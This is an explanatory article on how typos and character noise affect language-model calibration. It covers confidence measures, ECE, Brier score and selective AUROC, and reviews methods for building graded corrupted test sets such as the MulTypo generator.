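# How typos, character noise and degraded text affect the calibration of language models

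## Confidence, calibration and corrupted text

A language model can give its answer a confidence, a number between 0 and 1 that serves as the chance that the answer is right. The model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy over groups of answers, so that 80% of the answers with 80% confidence are right. Most research on calibration has used clean text, although the text models receive in practice often contains typing errors, odd casing or spacing, and damage from scanning, speech recognition or machine translation. Many studies have measured how such errors affect accuracy, but far fewer have also measured confidence.

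*DisCal* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of mathematical reasoning on misspelled questions, pairs "What is 15 divided by 3?" with "What is 15 diided by 3?" The answer to both is 5, and a human reader barely notices the missing letter. But suppose that over a thousand such questions, a model is right 86% of the time on the clean versions and 59% of the time on the misspelled ones. If the model is well calibrated, its average confidence should drop from about 0.86 to about 0.59. Ideally, its confidence would drop mainly on the questions that the misspelling caused it to get wrong.

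Those accuracies are close to measured ones. Zhang and colleagues changed one character per word in 30% of the non-numerical words of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model fell from 85.7% to 59.1%. Its confidence did not fall to match, and the average gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 9.7 to 35.8 percentage points.

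The division question alone can't show whether the model is well calibrated. Brom (2026) stresses in *Confidence Is Not a Promise* that calibration is a property of groups of answers. One wrong answer at 0.9 confidence is no evidence of a fault, because a calibrated model gets about one in ten of its answers at that confidence wrong.

### Four sources of confidence

When the possible answers form a fixed list, confidence can be the probability that the model gives to the option it chooses. An ordinary language model spreads its probability over all possible text, so the probabilities of the listed options add up to at most one, and researchers usually rescale them to sum to one. To turn an open question into a choice, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) showed a model a proposed answer, asked whether it was true or false, and read off the probability of "True". On a collection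 of multiple-choice tasks recast in this way, the paper found a 52-billion-parameter model quite well calibrated.

For free-form answers the usual choice is answer-token confidence. A model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each one a probability in view of everything before it. Answer-token confidence is the geometric mean of those probabilities over the *T* tokens of the final answer:

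$$c = \left(\prod_{t=1}^{T} p_t\right)^{1/T}$$

A two-token answer with token probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 scores 0.6, the square root of their product. Taking the root keeps long answers from scoring low just because they are long, but one low-probability token still lowers the whole score.

A model's confidence in an answer depends heavily on the text before it. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) held the answers of five open models fixed and changed only the preceding text. Average answer-token confidence was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answers. Although the answers were equally correct in both cases, most of the models would look underconfident in the first and all of them overconfident in the second. The questions in this experiment were clean, but a study comparing clean and corrupted text also has to keep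 the instructions around the question the same. Otherwise, the comparison will include the effect of the prompt.

Stated confidence is simpler to get because the user only has to ask the model for a probability. It doesn't require access to token probabilities, which some commercial services withhold. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, collected stated confidence from 11 models on clean questions and found that it averaged 88%, while accuracy was 79%.

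The last source is agreement among samples, also called self-consistency. The model answers the same question several times with some randomness, and its confidence is the share of answers that match. This method can reveal problems that token probabilities miss. In one *DisCal* example, a real user's question about rolling a die contained four typing errors. The model's first answer, 25%, was right and had an answer-token confidence of 0.9995. Of five attempts, including the first, three gave 25% and two gave 100%, so agreement among samples was 0.6.

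On clean text, agreement is often the best source of confidence. Nan, He and colleagues (2025), in *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?*, compared stated confidence, token probabilities and agreement on two models and three datasets, and agreement had the smallest calibration error in every comparison. Results are less clear on harder questions. Using 50 questions from GPQA, a test of advanced science, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that agreement tracked correctness most closely but stated confidence was the better guide to which answers to discard. The uncertainty intervals were wide enough to cover all these differences. A result about "the model's confidence" that was measured with one of these sources may therefore not hold for the others.

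### Calibration error, Brier score and ranking

Overconfidence is average confidence minus accuracy. In the survey by Michael and colleagues, it was 9 percentage points. A negative value means underconfidence, which most of the same models showed on easy science questions.

A single average can hide errors that cancel, and the standard measure, expected calibration error (ECE), avoids this by working in bins. It sorts answers by confidence into *M* bins, takes the distance between average confidence and accuracy in each, and weights each distance by the bin's share of the answers. As Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write it, with *n* answers in all and *n<sub>m</sub>* in bin *m*:

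$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\bigr|$$

In a made-up example, a model gives ten answers. Eight have confidence 0.9, and six of those are right. Two have confidence 0.4, and one of those is right. With one bin for confidence up to 0.5 and another for everything above, the upper bin has accuracy 0.75 and a distance of 0.15, and the lower bin has accuracy 0.5 and a distance of 0.10. ECE is 0.8 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.14. Overconfidence, which is mean confidence minus overall accuracy, is smaller at 0.80 − 0.70 = 0.10, because the lower bin is underconfident and offsets part of the upper bin's overconfidence.

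Expected calibration error (ECE) does not show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, so it needs to be reported with a separate measure of overconfidence. It also depends on the number of bins, and it tends to be too high when there are few answers per bin. A perfectly calibrated model can therefore have an ECE well above zero on a corrupted test set of a few hundred items.

The Brier score does without bins. In its simplest form it is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

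$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i - a_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better. The formula varies between papers. Brom adds up the squared differences over all the options of a question, and *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) also divides by the number of options. Brier scores from two papers are comparable only if both use the same formula.

Selective AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means that every right answer outranks every wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Only the order of the confidences matters, so halving them all doesn't change the score. This is the measure for anyone who wants to keep the trustworthy answers and send the rest to a person.

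The table compares the ten answers above (set A) with two other invented sets. Each set has seven right answers and three wrong ones.

| | Set A | Set B | Set C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence of the right answers | six at 0.9, one at 0.4 | all at 0.7 | all at 0.6 |
| Confidence of the wrong answers | two at 0.9, one at 0.4 | all at 0.7 | all at 0.4 |
| Overconfidence | 0.10 | 0 | −0.16 |
| ECE | 0.14 | 0 | 0.40 |
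| Brier score | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| Selective AUROC | 0.60 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Set B has a perfect ECE, but its confidence values are useless for choosing among answers because they are all the same. Set C has the worst ECE of the three, even though its confidence values separate every right answer from every wrong one. Temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores by one fitted number, could push the two values in set C towards 1 and 0, but it could not help tell the answers in set B apart.

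Set C has the lower, and therefore better, Brier score, and Ovadia and colleagues give the decomposition that explains why. The score equals the uncertainty in the outcomes, minus resolution (how well the confidence levels separate right answers from wrong ones), plus a penalty for miscalibration. With seven right answers in ten, the uncertainty is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Set B has zero resolution and no penalty, so its score is 0.21. Set C has the maximum resolution, 0.21, and a penalty of 0.16, so its score is 0.16.

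An experiment on corrupted text produced a result much like set B. In *Unsure but Certain*, Yadav, Patro and Agneeswaran (2026) studied LLaDA, a diffusion language model that fills in positions in order of confidence instead of from left to right. They trained a small detector on the model's internal states to recognise corrupted questions, then used its output as a confidence score. On 400 corrupted mathematics problems, its ECE was 0.012, the best of any method compared, but its selective AUROC was 0.533. The detector responds to noise in the question, which has little to do with whether a particular answer is wrong.

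### How one letter changes the input

Most language models process text through a subword tokenizer, which cuts it into pieces from a fixed vocabulary of character sequences that were frequent in a large body of text. A common word such as "divided" is usually a single piece. "Diided" is too rare to have an entry, so the tokenizer assembles it from shorter pieces, perhaps "di" and "ided". Each piece has its own number and its own learned representation inside the model. The missing letter therefore replaces one familiar piece with two that rarely occur together, and moves every later piece along by one position. Some typos produce a different known word, such as "eh" for "he". A larger model may have been trained on enough misspellings to recover the intended word from context, but it still has to work from different pieces than the correct spelling would have produced.

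### What can happen to confidence

Researchers studied calibration under changed data before they studied typing errors. Guo and colleagues (2017) found that the neural networks of the time were overconfident and corrected most of the problem with temperature scaling, which assumes that new data resembles the old. Ovadia and colleagues (2019) distorted images in 16 ways at five strengths and found that ECE rose as the distortion got stronger, even with temperature scaling. In *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, Desai and Durrett (2020) tested text classifiers on unfamiliar datasets. The ECE of one classifier, RoBERTa, rose from 1.8% on one test of commonsense reasoning to 11.9% on another.

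Four outcomes are possible when corrupted text lowers a model's accuracy. The figures below are invented and start from a model with accuracy 0.90, average confidence 0.90 and selective AUROC 0.80 on clean text.

| Outcome under corruption | Accuracy | Average confidence | Selective AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence falls with accuracy | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Confidence falls too little | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
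| Confidence falls too much | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Confidence stops ranking answers | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.50 |

In the first and most desirable case, the model's accuracy falls and its confidence falls with it. A small decision model in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) may be an example. With 20% character typos in a task about whether one sentence follows from another, its accuracy fell by 0.10 while ECE rose by 0.03. The interval around that rise runs from −0.02 to 0.09, so the data are consistent with either no change in calibration or a moderate decline.

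A model's confidence can fall substantially on corrupted text and still not fall enough to match its accuracy. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Transferable Post-hoc Calibration on Pretrained Transformers in Noisy Text Classification*, corrupted short messages in steps up to 50% and used BERT to classify the emotion in each. Accuracy fell from 93% to 31%, and expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.020 to 0.301. Average confidence can't differ from accuracy by more than the ECE, so it was at least 0.91 on clean text and at most 0.62 at the heaviest corruption.

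An excessive fall in confidence is the least harmful of the failures for safety, but a system that sends low-confidence answers for human review will then send many that were right. Average confidence and ECE are enough to detect this failure if a study reports both.

The fourth outcome can occur together with either of the two before it. When Yadav and colleagues swapped characters in LLaDA's questions, its accuracy fell from 0.560 to 0.373 and its selective AUROC from 0.666 to 0.575, while its average confidence moved only from 0.988 to 0.982. A clean baseline is indispensable because the model was already badly overconfident on the original questions. Without that baseline, its high confidence on misspelled text could be mistaken for an effect of the misspelling.

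A model may also keep both its accuracy and its calibration, particularly when the corruption is light or the model is good at recovering the intended words. Overall calibration can stay similar even when individual answers change. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) compared original French inputs with lightly and heavily altered versions and found cases where overall ECE changed only slightly, although results within some confidence bins differed more. Among answers that Qwen3-14B gave with 40% to 50% confidence, average confidence was about 46% on both the original and the heavily altered text, but 51% of those answers were right on the original and 34% on the altered version.

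## Building graded sets of corrupted text

A graded test set contains every question several times, first as clean text and then with a rising number of errors. The right answer has to stay the same in every version. Otherwise, a fall in accuracy could come from a wrong answer key instead of the model. The table shows an invented question of 20 words, counting each number as a word.

| Corruption rate | Question |
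|---|---|
| 0% | Rosa packs 24 rolls into boxes of 6 and sells each box for €5. How much money does she collect? |
| 10% | Rosa pacs 24 rolls into boxes of 6 and sells each box for €5. How much money does she collrct? |
| 20% | Rosa pacs 24 rollks into bxoes of 6 and sells each box for €5. How much money does she collrct? |
| 40% | Rosa pacs 24 rollks inot bxoes of 6 and sels eahc box for €5. How muvh money does she collrct? |

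The answer is €20 in every row. Each row keeps the errors of the row above and adds new ones. You can build such a set by listing the question's words in random order once, choosing one edit for each word, and applying the first two, four and eight edits. If each row had its own random selection of words, the question could be easier at 20% than at 10% just because the errors at 20% missed the important words.

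### Kinds of error and units of severity

The example uses four kinds of edit. "Pacs" has a deletion, "rollks" an insertion, "collrct" a replacement and "bxoes" a swap of neighbouring letters. The right mixture depends on which errors the test should imitate. *Character-based Surprisal as a Model of Reading Difficulty* (Hahn and Bisk, 2019) took misspellings from a corpus of human edits for an experiment on human reading. About 36% of them were phonetic errors, 17% deletions, 11% swaps or repeated letters, 10.5% keyboard errors and 8% insertions. A generator that imitates only typing slips will miss most of the phonetic errors.

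Severity can be measured in several units. In the last row of the example, 40% of the words contain an error. The eight edits amount to about 11% of the question's 74 characters, not counting spaces and punctuation. The Levenshtein distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns the clean question into the corrupted one. Here it is 11, because each of the three swaps counts as two edits.

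A rate per character damages far more words than the same rate per word. If every character has probability *p* of changing, a word of *L* characters contains at least one error with probability

$$1-(1-p)^L$$

If each character is corrupted independently with probability *p* = 0.1, 41% of five-letter words and 65% of ten-letter words contain at least one error. "10% noise" can therefore mean lightly damaged text or text in which about half the words are wrong, depending on whether the rate is per word or per character.

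The corruption rate in a program's settings may also differ from the rate in the finished text. In one test of LLaDA, Yadav and colleagues replaced words with real misspellings from a Wikipedia list of 3,212 entries. They set the replacement rate to 60%, but only 15.9% of the words changed, because most words had no entry in the list. The share of words that changed is the useful figure to report.

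### The MulTypo generator

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, built a generator called MulTypo that imitates typing errors on the keyboards of 12 languages. They used it to measure accuracy and translation quality in 18 open models, but they did not measure confidence. The user chooses a typo rate, and the program then works as follows:

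1. It multiplies the typo rate by the number of words and rounds the result to get the number of typos.
2. It picks a word at random, giving longer words a higher probability.
3. It picks an edit. Insertion has a probability of 15.25%, and replacement, deletion and swap have 28.25% each.
4. It picks a position in the word. The first letter has a weight of 0, the second 0.1 and the last 0.2, and the weights of the letters in between rise in equal steps.
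5. It makes the edit. A replacement or insertion uses the key directly to the left or right on the same row. A swap is possible only if different hands type the two characters.
6. It checks the result and tries another kind of edit if this one was invalid or left the word unchanged. After a successful edit it halves the word's weight and returns to step 2, until it has made enough typos or run out of attempts.

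In step 2, the probability of choosing word *w<sub>i</sub>* is proportional to the square root of its length:

$$P(w_i)=\frac{\sqrt{|w_i|}}{\sum_j \sqrt{|w_j|}}$$

In the question about Rosa, "collect" has a weight of 2.65 and "of" has 1.41, so "collect" is nearly twice as likely to receive the first typo. In "packs", step 4 gives the letters probabilities of 0, 17, 22, 28 and 33%. Zhao and colleagues took these patterns from earlier research, which found that errors are rare at the start of a word and that fingers slip sideways more often than up or down. "Each" can become "eahc" because the left hand types *c* and the right hand types *h*. The program can also swap a letter with the space after it, as in the German "de rTeile" for "der Teile".

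Step 6 halves a word's weight but doesn't set it to zero, so the same word can receive two typos. A typo rate of 40% can therefore produce a corruption rate somewhat below 40%.

MulTypo never alters numbers, whether in digits or in words, because it skips any word that contains an item from its list of numbers. The English list includes "one", "eight" and "ten", so "money", "weight" and "often" never get typos either. It doesn't include "half", "twice" or "dozen", which anyone building a mathematics test should add. Checking typos against a dictionary would also catch those that produce a different real word, such as "nor" for "not".

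The instructions around each question also stay clean. However, Zhao and colleagues usually put three worked examples before the question, and they added typos to everything in these examples except the answers. This is a sensible way to test accuracy in a messy setting, but it complicates a comparison of confidence, which depends on the text before the answer. Keeping the worked examples clean would isolate the effect of errors in the question.

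Tasks with two texts raise another problem, because separate random typos can make matching words look different. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* used HANS, a test in which models tend to rely on exact word overlap between two sentences. In one condition, 20% character typos slightly lowered ECE, which the paper attributes to the typos disrupting this shortcut. The uncertainty interval for the change included zero, but the mechanism is plausible for any task that involves matching words.

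### Human judgements and real typos

Zhao and colleagues asked people whether MulTypo's errors looked natural. In each language, at least 15 participants judged 30 sentences. Half came from MulTypo and half from a naive generator that makes the same four kinds of edit while ignoring the keyboard. Each half had five sentences at each of three typo rates: 10%, 40% and 70%. For English, participants judged an average of 10.0 of MulTypo's 15 sentences natural, compared with 4.8 of the naive generator's 15.

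The paper is inconsistent about the number of languages in this test. The text describes seven, with a significant advantage for MulTypo in six, but the tables give results for 12, with a significant advantage in 11. Twelve is probably correct, since the tables also give the participants' fluency, age and gender for each language. Arabic is the exception in both versions, with 6.0 natural sentences from MulTypo and 6.6 from the naive generator.

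The evidence is weaker for some languages. Nine of the 15 judges for Georgian, and eight of the 15 each for Armenian and Bengali, were not native or near-native speakers. Tamil judges accepted only 6.1 of MulTypo's 15 sentences, though they accepted even fewer, 5.1, from the naive generator. In every language, sentences looked less natural as the typo rate rose, so a set with a 70% typo rate is better treated as a stress test than as a sample of what people type.

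In a second test, Zhao and colleagues compared MulTypo with the naive generator and with WikiTypos, a collection of real corrections from Wikipedia's edit history. They inserted errors from all three into five tasks at three rates and tested a small Gemma model on the results. They conclude that MulTypo's effect generally lies between those of the other two, but in their figures the model scored highest with MulTypo in 12 of the 15 comparisons. On school mathematics at a 70% typo rate, it scored 38.8 with MulTypo, 16.4 with WikiTypos and 12.0 with the naive generator.

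MulTypo may therefore underestimate the harm from real errors, especially at high rates. WikiTypos is an imperfect standard, though, because some of its corrections change a word to one with a different meaning, which can make a question harder for reasons unrelated to spelling.

### Two recipes from calibration studies

In their 2023 study of noisy text classification, Zhang and colleagues used four methods from the TextAttack software package, each at five strengths. Only CharSwap edits characters. EDA replaces words with synonyms and inserts, moves or deletes words at random. The other two methods replace words, one with synonyms from the WordNet database and the other with words that have similar numerical representations.

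These word changes can alter the meaning. One message in the emotion dataset describes someone who feels "sad and sorry" but will "snap out of it soon". The WordNet method changed "sorry" to "no-count" and "ill", which the writer had typed for "I'll", to "badly". The other replacement method changed "snap" to "snapshot". In emotion recognition, such edits might change the correct label. An average over all four methods mixes the effects of spelling errors and changed wording, so the CharSwap results are the relevant ones for typos.

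CharSwap has its own grading problem, because a higher noise level doesn't always damage more words. The paper shows one 16-word message at noise levels from 10% to 50%. The same six words contain errors at 30% and 50%, but the number of edits rises from eight to 18, counting a swap as one. "Confident" becomes "confdiet" at 30% and "clonDdiet" at 50%, while "baby" becomes "bby" and then "pYbby". In this message at least, the extra edits make the damaged words harder to recognise. The capitals in the middle of words are also unlike ordinary typing errors.

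The *DisCal* study makes one edit in each chosen word to avoid repeated damage. It alters 10, 20 or 30% of the words and leaves numbers and mathematical symbols unchanged. The main experiments apply one randomly chosen kind of edit to each question. In a separate experiment, the kind of edit is chosen anew for each word, which is closer to how errors occur in practice.

Its replacements are less realistic. "James" became "Ja3es", "He" became "?e", and in one sentence a closing bracket replaced the word "a". Some insertions added symbols, as in "How$". People rarely make such slips. In a mathematics problem, a stray digit, as in "s9rint" for "sprint", could also be mistaken for a quantity, even though the original numbers are intact.

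These characters may have affected the results. With 30% of words altered on GSM8K, the ECE of answer-token confidence was 0.56 for replacements and 0.49 for insertions, compared with 0.18 for deletions and 0.15 for swaps. Deletions and swaps never introduce a new character. Repeating the experiment with neighbouring letters in place of digits and symbols would show how much of the difference comes from the choice of characters. Whatever the cause, a test set should record the kind of edit in every item, because differences this large are lost when results are averaged across kinds.

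### Why numbers need protection

If a swap turns Rosa's 24 rolls into 42, she fills seven boxes and collects €35. The corrupted question still makes sense, but its right answer has changed. An answer of €35 is now correct but would be marked wrong under the old answer key.

If corruption changes the right answers but the answer key stays the same, a calibrated model can look overconfident. Suppose that the corruption changes the right answer to a fraction *f* of the questions, and that a perfectly calibrated model answers the corrupted questions as written, with accuracy and average confidence both equal to *a*. Its accuracy against the old key would be about (1 − *f*)*a*, so it would seem overconfident by about *fa*. With *f* = 0.1 and *a* = 0.8, that is about 8 percentage points.

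The swaps that Yadav and colleagues applied to GSM8K left every number intact in only 46% of the corrupted questions. In their list of limitations, they say the corruption leaves numbers intact, but this is true only of their separate test with real misspellings. Altered numbers do not seem to explain why LLaDA's confidence ranked its answers so poorly, because when they checked, selective AUROC was 0.550 on questions with intact numbers and 0.564 on the others. The measured accuracy and ECE are harder to trust, because both depend on the answer key.

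LLaDA's accuracy was 76.5% on text with real misspellings, compared with 37% under swaps. Yadav and colleagues attribute the difference to the intact numbers, which kept the problems solvable. But accuracy on clean text was only 56.0%, and it is hard to see how misspelling a question could make it easier. The clean and misspelled runs probably differed in something besides the text, and the paper does not explain the gap between them.

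The higher score in the misspelling test may be due to a larger generation budget. LLaDA produces an answer over a series of steps, and Yadav and colleagues suggest that their clean results trail those of an earlier study partly because they used a smaller budget. Figures in *Revise, Don't Freeze* (Yu, Zhang and Fu, 2026) imply an accuracy of about 55% for the unmodified model on GSM8K with 64 steps, which is close to the 56.0%. Neither paper confirms that the budget explains the higher score.

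Without a clean run under the same settings, the 76.5% can't show how much real misspellings harm the model. The same doubt applies to the reported fall in selective AUROC from 0.666 to 0.633, which uses the same clean baseline. Every corrupted set needs its own clean run with the same model version, instructions, generation settings and method of extracting answers.

### Can people still read the text?

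Even with the numbers protected, corruption can make the rest of a question unreadable. If no reader could recover the question, a wrong answer is little evidence of how well the model copes with typos. The model's confidence should still fall, but the experiment then measures how it responds to missing information.

Hahn and Bisk tracked the eye movements of 16 native English speakers as they read 20 newspaper texts with errors in either 10% or 50% of the words. The errors were either swapped letters or natural misspellings. After each text, the participants answered a question with four options, and got 72% right. In an earlier study with the same texts and no errors, readers scored 70%.

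Readers spent about 24 milliseconds longer on a misspelled word when they first reached it. In texts with errors in half the words, they also spent about 7 milliseconds longer on each word, including the correct ones. They were more likely to look directly at words in texts with swapped letters than in texts with natural misspellings, which suggests that swaps are harder to read.

These results support using fairly high corruption rates, but only for similar material. The newspaper texts averaged 323 words, so a reader who missed one word could often recover its meaning from the rest. A mathematics question may mention a crucial relation only once. The comparison with clean text also involved different participants. The 72% combines both error rates, so comprehension could have been lower at the 50% rate.

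A language model is a poor substitute for human readers in this check. Yadav and colleagues used a Llama model to judge whether each corrupted question kept the original numbers and still asked the same thing. The model accepted 28% of the corrupted questions, whereas a simple comparison of the numbers accepted 46%. The two methods agreed barely more often than chance (Cohen's kappa of 0.08, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 perfect agreement).

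A better check is to show people only the corrupted questions and ask them to write the clean versions. A question passes if the reader's version has the right numbers, the right relations between them and the right quantity to be found. The highest corruption rate should be checked first, since a set that passes there will usually pass at lower rates. If readers correctly restore all 100 questions in a random sample, the true failure rate is probably below about 3%. Questions that fail should be removed from both the clean and corrupted sets, so that the two still contain the same items.

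### How many random versions to make

A typo in "each" may mislead a model when a typo in "box" would not, so one corrupted version of a question shows only one possible effect. The *DisCal* study made a single corrupted version of each question. Yadav and colleagues repeated their letter swaps with four random seeds, which changed the letters that moved but not the corruption rate. The selective AUROC of LLaDA's confidence was 0.575 in the main run, 0.626 in another, and 0.600 on average across all four.

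Extra versions help less than extra questions. Let *B* be the variance between questions in the model's chance of answering correctly, and *W* the average variance between versions of the same question. With *N* questions and *D* versions of each, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{B+W/D}{N}}$$

For a model with 60% accuracy, plausible values would be *B* = 0.16 and *W* = 0.08. With 400 questions, the standard error is then 2.4 percentage points with one version of each question, 2.1 with four, and never less than 2.0 with any number of versions. Using 800 questions with one version each would reduce it to 1.7. Several versions per question are most useful when questions are scarce, as in competition mathematics.

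Versions of the same question are not independent, so 400 questions in four versions do not count as 1,600 separate items. Resampling to calculate an uncertainty interval should therefore draw whole questions, each with all its versions.

### Corruption sets that record confidence

Several studies from 2026 combine corrupted text with a measure of confidence. The table lists them beside the 2023 study and MulTypo.

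| Study | Errors | Severity | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues (2023) | Character edits and three kinds of word change | Five strengths | Probability of the chosen class |
| Zhang and colleagues (*DisCal*) | One character edit per chosen word | 10, 20 and 30% of words | Token probabilities, agreement among samples, stated confidence |
| Yadav and colleagues | Swaps, keyboard replacements, insertions, deleted words, real misspellings | Settings of 5, 10, 15 and 30%; 15.9% of words for real misspellings | Answer-token confidence, agreement among samples |
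| Brom | Typos and mixed noise, in English and Portuguese | Typos at 10% of words, mixed noise at 10 and 20% | Confidence of decision models |
| *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* | Five families of changes, including character typos | 20% for character typos | Confidence of decision models |
| Zhao and colleagues | Keyboard typos in 12 languages | 10, 40 and 70% typo rate | Not measured |

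None of these sets combines keyboard-based typos, numbers protected from corruption, several corruption rates and a measure of confidence. The simplest way to build one would be to run MulTypo on an existing benchmark and save the model's token probabilities along with its answers.

Brom also searched for harmful typos instead of drawing them at random. The search was greedy, choosing the most damaging typo at each step, and Brom counted how many typos it took to change a model's decision. This method suits tests of systems that face deliberate manipulation. It overstates the harm from ordinary typing, because users don't choose the most damaging typos, so its results should be kept separate from averages over random errors.

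## Measuring how calibration changes with severity

Researchers can measure the effect of corruption by giving the same model every version of every question under the same settings. For each answer, they save the question, the corruption rate, the random seed, the confidence and whether the answer was right. They then calculate accuracy, average confidence, overconfidence, ECE, the Brier score and selective AUROC at every corruption rate, including 0%.

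The questions must be the same at every rate. A model may respond to a badly damaged question with a request for clarification, or with a paragraph instead of the required option letter. Leaving out such responses removes some of the hardest questions from the heavily corrupted sets, so the model looks more accurate there than it is. Counting them as wrong and reporting how many there were at each rate is safer.

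### BERT on misspelled messages

Zhang and colleagues' CharSwap results for BERT on emotion classification form a complete severity series. BERT dates from 2018, so the results are a poor guide to current language models, but they show how to read such a series. The test set had 4,000 messages and six possible emotions, and ECE was calculated with 10 bins. The first three columns of the table come from the paper, with accuracy rounded, and the last two are calculated from its figures.

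| Noise level | Accuracy | ECE | Implied average confidence | Points of confidence lost per point of accuracy lost since the previous level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 93.1% | 0.020 | 95.1% | |
| 10% | 83.5% | 0.099 | 93.4% | 0.18 |
| 20% | 67.8% | 0.220 | 89.8% | 0.23 |
| 30% | 51.6% | 0.291 | 80.7% | 0.56 |
| 40% | 37.3% | 0.321 | 69.4% | 0.79 |
| 50% | 31.2% | 0.301 | 61.3% | 1.33 |

Zhang and colleagues did not print average confidence, but it follows from accuracy and ECE if BERT was overconfident in every bin. In that case, the distance in each bin is confidence minus accuracy, and the weighted distances add up to the overall difference:

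$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{n_m}{n}\,(\text{conf}_m-\text{acc}_m)=\text{average confidence}-\text{accuracy}$$

Average confidence is then accuracy plus ECE. This would put it at about 95% on clean text and 61% at the highest noise level.

The assumption that average confidence equals accuracy plus ECE tends to hold when a model is badly overconfident and to fail when it is nearly calibrated. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* reports both cases for a small decision model. On HANS, its average confidence was 0.876 and its accuracy was 0.663, and the difference, 0.213, equals its ECE. On e-SNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, its accuracy was 0.863 and its ECE was 0.037, so the assumption would give an average confidence of 0.900, when the actual figure was 0.848.

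BERT was probably overconfident in most bins on the corrupted messages. A correction that only lowers confidence cut its ECE on them from 0.217 to 0.076, averaged over all noise levels and four kinds of noise. Lowering confidence would have raised ECE if underconfidence had been the main problem. The clean figure of 95% is less certain, because without the assumption, clean confidence could be anywhere from 91% to 95%.

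### How much of the loss confidence followed

A useful summary is the fall in average confidence divided by the fall in accuracy. With *c* for average confidence, *a* for accuracy, and subscripts 0 and *k* for the clean text and corruption rate *k*:

$$r_k=\frac{c_0-c_k}{a_0-a_k}$$

A ratio of 1 means that confidence fell as much as accuracy, and a ratio of 0 means that confidence did not change. Between clean text and 50% noise, BERT's accuracy fell by 62 points and its implied confidence by 34, a ratio of 0.55. Even if the assumption about the bins is wrong, the ratio is at least 0.48.

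Confidence fell more slowly at first than that average suggests. Over the first two noise levels, accuracy fell by 25 points and implied confidence by only 5, a ratio of 0.21. Most of the fall in confidence came later, when about half or more of the answers were already wrong. The lightest noise levels are the most relevant to ordinary typing errors, and BERT's confidence responded least there.

The ratio has two weaknesses. It ignores the starting point, so a model that is 40 points overconfident on clean text can have a perfect ratio of 1 and still be 40 points overconfident on corrupted text. It is also unstable when accuracy barely changes. If accuracy falls by one point and the uncertainty in that fall is also one point, almost any ratio is possible.

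Plotting average confidence against accuracy, with one dot per corruption rate, shows both the starting point and the ratio. A calibrated model's dots lie on the diagonal. The plot also makes it easier to compare studies that measure severity in different units, because severity isn't on either axis.

### Why ECE fell at the highest noise level

BERT's ECE improved from 0.321 at 40% noise to 0.301 at 50%, even though its accuracy fell by 6 points. Its implied confidence fell by 8 points, which narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy. The improvement is small, at about twice the standard error for two independent samples of 4,000 messages, but there is good reason to expect it.

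Accuracy falls more slowly as it approaches the level of guessing, while confidence can keep falling. Random guessing among six emotions is right 16.7% of the time, and always choosing the most common emotion may do better. If the text became completely unreadable and the classifier gave each emotion a probability of one sixth, its ECE would be close to zero even though its predictions would be useless. ECE will therefore tend to rise and then fall when confidence starts falling later than accuracy.

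The Brier score can improve in the same way. If a calibrated model gives every answer the same confidence, its Brier score is *a*(1 − *a*), where *a* is its accuracy. This is highest when half the answers are right. At BERT's accuracies, such a model would score 0.064 on clean text, 0.250 at 30% noise and 0.214 at 50%. The Brier score also rises when accuracy falls from a high level, even if calibration stays perfect. In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, heavier errors in French text consistently raised the Brier scores of six models, but their accuracy also fell, so the rise alone is not evidence of worse calibration.

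ECE can also stay nearly the same while a model changes from overconfident to underconfident. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) gives an example, although the errors were in the training labels rather than the input text. Models trained on the original labels were overconfident by 6.6 points, with an ECE of 7.0%. A model trained with 10% wrong labels was underconfident by 4.6 points, with an ECE of 6.4%.

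Selective AUROC does not always fall steadily as severity rises, either. Yadav and colleagues measured it for LLaDA on mathematics questions with swapped letters. It fell from 0.666 on clean text to 0.627 at 5% severity, 0.614 at 10% and 0.575 at 15%, then rose to 0.671 at 30%. Accuracy fell throughout, so at 30% the model gave fewer right answers than on clean text but ranked its answers about as well. Chance may explain much of this pattern, because the 95% interval at 15% severity runs from 0.517 to 0.633 and each severity used a single random set of errors.

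### Small samples and the choice of bins

ECE is biased upwards because it adds up distances, which are never negative. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) explains that even if a model is perfectly calibrated, the accuracy observed in a bin will differ from its average confidence by chance, and every such difference adds to ECE. For a perfectly calibrated model, with *c<sub>m</sub>* as the average confidence in bin *m*, the expected value is roughly

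$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{n_m}{n}\sqrt{\frac{c_m(1-c_m)}{n_m}}$$

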